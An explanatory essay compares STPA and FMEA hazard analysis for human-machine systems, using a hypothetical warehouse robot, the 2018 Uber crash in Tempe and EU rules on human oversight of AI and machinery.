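Systems can reach dangerous states without a malfunction. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required. The software on the pilot's aircraft could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

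One could fairly say that the design failed, but the fault lay in how the pilot's task and the software's function fitted together, so testing either against its own specification would not have revealed it. Stories like this are evidence that such accidents happen, but we can't tell from them what share of all accidents they make up.

The claim about testing is the most open to challenge, because engineers can sometimes combine separate results. They prove that a program is safe as long as its inputs meet some condition, and then prove that whatever supplies the inputs always meets it. This works well between two programs, but nobody can prove that an operator will always look down the aisle before restarting a robot. Somebody also has to choose the conditions and check that they match, which itself means analysing the whole system.

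So testing the human and the machine separately is useful but not enough. Evidence is still needed on whether any particular method of whole-system analysis will find the dangerous states.

### Joint cognitive systems

The idea is much older than the Toulouse group's work. In a 1983 paper, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued that designers should study what the human and the machine do together, instead of treating them as separate parts with an interface between them. Their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* defines a cognitive system, roughly, as anything that can use experience to change its behaviour and so keep control of a situation. A joint cognitive system combines at least one cognitive system with another or with a tool. A driver and a car form one, and the main question is how the pair keeps or loses control.

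Hollnagel and Woods count something as part of a system if it matters to the system's purpose and the system can control it. A system made up of a driver and a car includes the brakes but not the weather. For a company running a fleet of cars, the system also includes the drivers' working conditions. Leveson and Thomas similarly include whatever the designers have some control over.

An example in their handbook shows why it can be better to study the human and the machine together than separately. A flight simulator at the University of Graz had the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft, but the simulator's pedals kept breaking. In a real aircraft, the nose dips slightly as the aircraft comes to a stop, and pilots use this dip to judge when they have braked enough. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. Braking force therefore depends on the machine's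 response as well as on the pilot, and an engineer who looked at each separately might have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots.

### A warehouse robot that two agents can stop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of keeping a process under control. Its four steps are to define what must not happen, draw a diagram of who controls what, find the control actions that could be dangerous, and work out why they might occur.

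In a hypothetical example, a robot carries shelves through a warehouse where people also work. An operator at a desk watches the aisles through cameras, while the robot's software scans the floor ahead with a laser. Both the operator and the software can stop or restart the robot, which follows whichever command came last.

The loss to prevent is an injury. One hazard is that the robot moves while somebody is within its reach. Another is that it stands still where it blocks a fire exit. The next step is to list what each controller can do and what it has to go on:

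| | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | Stop, restart | Stop, restart |
| Feedback | Camera pictures; a screen that shows "moving" or "stopped" | Scanner readings; wheel speed |
| Model of the process | Who is in the aisle; whether the robot is moving | Whether the path ahead is clear; whether the robot is moving |
| Missing from the model | Why the software stopped the robot | Whether the operator also wants it stopped |

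The last row already points to trouble. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each gives at least one example here:

| How the action is unsafe | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Does not stop for a person beside the robot, where the scanner cannot see | Does not stop the robot, expecting the software to do it |
| Given when dangerous | Restarts while the operator is keeping the robot still to protect somebody | Restarts while a person whom only the scanner detected is in the way |
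| Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too late to avoid a person | Restarts before a worker has stepped back |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | Ends its stop as soon as a person steps out of the scanner's view | Keeps the robot stopped in front of a fire exit |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways in which these could come about. One goes like this:

1. A pallet blocks the aisle, and the software stops the robot.
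2. A worker kneels beside the robot to pick up a fallen box. The operator sees this and presses "stop". The robot is already still, so nothing changes.
3. A colleague moves the pallet, and the scanner finds a clear path.
4. The software restarts the robot, which hits the worker.

The scanner detected the path correctly, the software followed its rule, and the operator did what the job required. In the opposite case, the software stops the robot for a person in the cameras' blind spot, the screen shows only "stopped", and the operator sees an empty aisle and restarts the robot.

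Both accidents have the same remedy, which is to record each agent's stop separately:

robot may move = operator permits it AND software permits it

Each agent then has a control guarantee over its own stop. But if the radio link fails while the operator is holding the robot stopped, the robot might block the fire exit until somebody repairs the link. The design therefore also needs a safe way for people nearby to move the robot, such as releasing its brakes and pushing it. The analyst has to recheck the tables after each change, much as Rushby repeated his search after each repair to the autopilot.

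### A failure list for the same robot

A more traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), goes through the parts and asks how each could fail. For the robot alone, the list might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Stops working | Robot cannot see people | Software stops the robot if readings cease |
| Brake | Wears out | Robot stops late | Inspections; a second brake |
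| Radio link | Drops out | Operator's "stop" does not arrive | Robot stops by itself |
| Motor controller | Sticks on | Robot ignores "stop" | A separate switch cuts the power |

A warehouse that ignored this list would soon have an accident, but the list does not cover what happened to the kneeling worker, because nothing failed in that case. Neither a second scanner with the same view nor more reliable brakes would have prevented that accident. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem either, because in such a test only the software stops the robot, so restarting when the path is clear is always correct.

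The two methods differ less than they seem to. STPA also covers the worn brake, as a reason why a correct "stop" command might have no effect. An analyst using FMEA could list "software restarts at the wrong moment" as a failure, and would then have to ask what makes a moment wrong, which leads to considering the operator. FMEA also often ranks failures by likelihood, which STPA does not. STPA mainly adds a routine that makes the analyst consider the operator every time.

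### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives enough detail to analyse the crash in the same way. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

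| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The operator looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
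| About 1 | 43 mph | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber therefore knew about the hazard but had prepared only its operators for it, not its software.

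Uber suppressed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The other was that Volvo had not designed the brake module to decide which of two sources of braking commands had authority. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

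The operator's task was to watch the road, keep hands and feet near the controls, and step in when necessary. During the trip, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and a television show was streaming on the operator's phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, after a tablet made it easier to record events. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In under a year, the company's occasional checks had caught 18 operators using phones, and it dismissed nine of them.

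Put together, the four parts of the system relied on one another in a circle:

| Part | What it could do | What Uber's design took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steer, and brake up to a limit | The operator would handle emergencies |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Warn and brake | Uber's software and the operator made it unnecessary |
| Operator | Take over at any time | One person could watch a mostly reliable machine for hours |
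| Company supervision | Set crew sizes and check recordings | Training and rules would keep operators attentive |

An account of the operator alone would correctly record a serious breach of duty, but it would leave out that the software tracked an object for more than four seconds before recognising an emergency, then gave no alert for another second. It would also do nothing to protect against the next distracted operator. An account of the software alone would leave out the two to four seconds that an attentive person could have used, and the company's decision to remove the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

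Repairing one part of the system may also help less than expected. Uber limited how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³). A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking within these limits 1.2 seconds before impact, instead of waiting, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Raising the second limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber did after the crash, would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Uber also made the software remember where an object had been, kept Volvo's braking switched on with a rule for which braking system had priority, put a second person back in the car and began to monitor the driver's gaze in real time.

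All this is easier to see after a crash, and nobody has shown that a team using STPA in 2017 would have found the same combination and persuaded the company to act on it.

### Whether whole-system methods find more hazards

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods did, and many more, at a much lower cost. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Leveson invented the method, and their handbook gives no figures, referring readers to presentations at the developers' own workshops.

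An outside comparison was less favourable to STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that they gave similar results. One system is limited evidence, but if STPA were always far superior, the difference should have been obvious there.

More recent work mostly applies the method rather than testing it. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) rates methods for centres that control ships from land. It considers four sources of hazard: data links, interfaces, operators, and functions that cause harm while working as intended. STPA covers all four, and FMEA, with extensions, covers all but the last. The ratings are expert judgements of whether a method covers a topic at all, not how well. The paper also accepts the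 alternative of combining a technical method with one designed for human factors.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) shows the operator-related problems that STPA is used to find, all of which a designer can change: missing, late or unclear feedback, a wrong understanding of how the machine behaves, and errors in manuals or instructions. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* uses a version of the method extended to coordination between agents. In trials by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment with several drones at once, observers saw poor communication, unclear roles, and operators and drones pursuing different goals. The extended method is meant to find such problems, but these observations don't prove that the analysis would have predicted them.

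In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) consider electric aircraft that take off vertically and divide the pilot's work in new ways. They argue that showing such aircraft to be safe requires a body of relevant, reproducible research. Hazard analysis needs such research too. A good test would give two groups of analysts the same design, with known flaws hidden in it, and record which flaws each group found and how long it took.

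### Whether separate scores predict a team's performance

Testing an operator and a robot separately is unlikely to show how well they will perform together, because the same individual scores can lead to very different team scores. Suppose an operator chooses correctly between two tracks 90% of the time and a robot 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 72% of the time, and exactly one is right 26% of the time. The team would score 98% if it always followed the right member when the two disagreed, and 72% if it always followed the wrong one.

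Experiments suggest that real teams often handle disagreement badly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the better member and to lose when the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI was much weaker, and few resembled steering a robot. Some of the results from Chiou and colleagues' maze show that a loss is not inevitable.

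Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, propose a measure that makes the difference visible. It counts the errors that the operator and the robot make, and how many of them either one corrects:

recovery rate = (own errors corrected + other's errors corrected) / all errors

In an invented example, an operator makes 20 errors and corrects 10 of them, and a robot makes 30 and corrects 12. Testing them separately would give a combined recovery rate of 22 out of 50, or 44%. If the operator also corrects 9 of the robot's remaining errors and the robot corrects 6 of the operator's, the team's rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. This rate counts a scratched bumper the same as a fatal collision and leaves out errors introduced by mistaken corrections, so a designer would need to account for severity and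 for those new errors.

### What European law asks manufacturers to assess

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

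These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

The amendment also took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write that the European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Both are trade union officials who object to this gap. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows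 whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the changes simplify compliance and keep the law's main provisions.

The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027 and requires that reasonably foreseeable human error not make control systems dangerous. Autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the machine and its surroundings, warns of danger, and lets the supervisor stop and start the machine or move it to a safe position.

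In the invented warehouse example, the robot's operator has a working stop button. If it is an emergency stop, the Regulation gives good protection, because releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. After an ordinary stop, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself as long as this creates no hazard. The robot that hit the kneeling worker would break that condition, but the manufacturer would discover this in advance only by considering the operator's stop and the software's restart together. The Regulation requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method that would find this combination.

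ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, considers the whole system when it deals with physical contact. Its 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for the application, meaning the robot with its tool, workpiece, surroundings and task. It refers to collaborative applications rather than collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe beside people when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife. Extending this approach to what information the operator and the robot each act on, and to who may restart the robot, takes more than measuring forces and distances.

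### Cost, weak models of people and blurred responsibility

The work grows quickly as controllers and actions are added. The warehouse robot has two controllers with two actions each, and each action can be unsafe in four ways, so the analyst starts with 16 questions. A system with ten controllers and five actions each produces 200 questions. It also has 1,125 pairs of actions by different controllers, before the analyst considers the circumstances in which each pair might occur. Software updates can make part of the analysis out of date.

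Leveson and Thomas keep the analysis small by starting with a coarse model, in which a whole flight crew counts as one controller, and adding detail only where it matters. They also advise starting before the design is settled, when changes are easier. Analysts can skip most pairs of actions that do not affect the same process. These measures keep the effort reasonable for a robot that could kill somebody. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a short list of possible failures and some trials at home may be enough.

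A second objection is that nobody has a good model of what operators will do. STPA partly avoids this problem because the analyst considers what an operator could believe, not what the operator probably will believe. The analyst doesn't need a theory of attention to see that an operator whose screen shows only "stopped" could be wrong about the reason. But a worst-case analysis, like a search for dead transitions, does not show which problems are likely, so designers still need experiments with people.

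The objection about responsibility is the most serious. If software, brakes, operator, managers and regulators all contributed to a death, the people responsible for each can blame the others. The NTSB partly avoided this by ranking its conclusions. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. However, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

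The courts did not spread responsibility nearly as widely. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. So in this case, a detailed account of the whole system did not let the individual escape responsibility. The danger was closer to the one Elish describes, in which the person nearest the controls takes the blame.

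A whole-system analysis can make responsibility clearer if engineers do it before anything goes wrong. In Leveson and Thomas's method, analysts write down what each controller must ensure, then check that it has the actions and feedback to do so. Analysts applying this method to Uber's cars would have had to name somebody responsible for noticing that an operator had stopped watching the road. At the time of the crash, Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also doing the safety manager's job.
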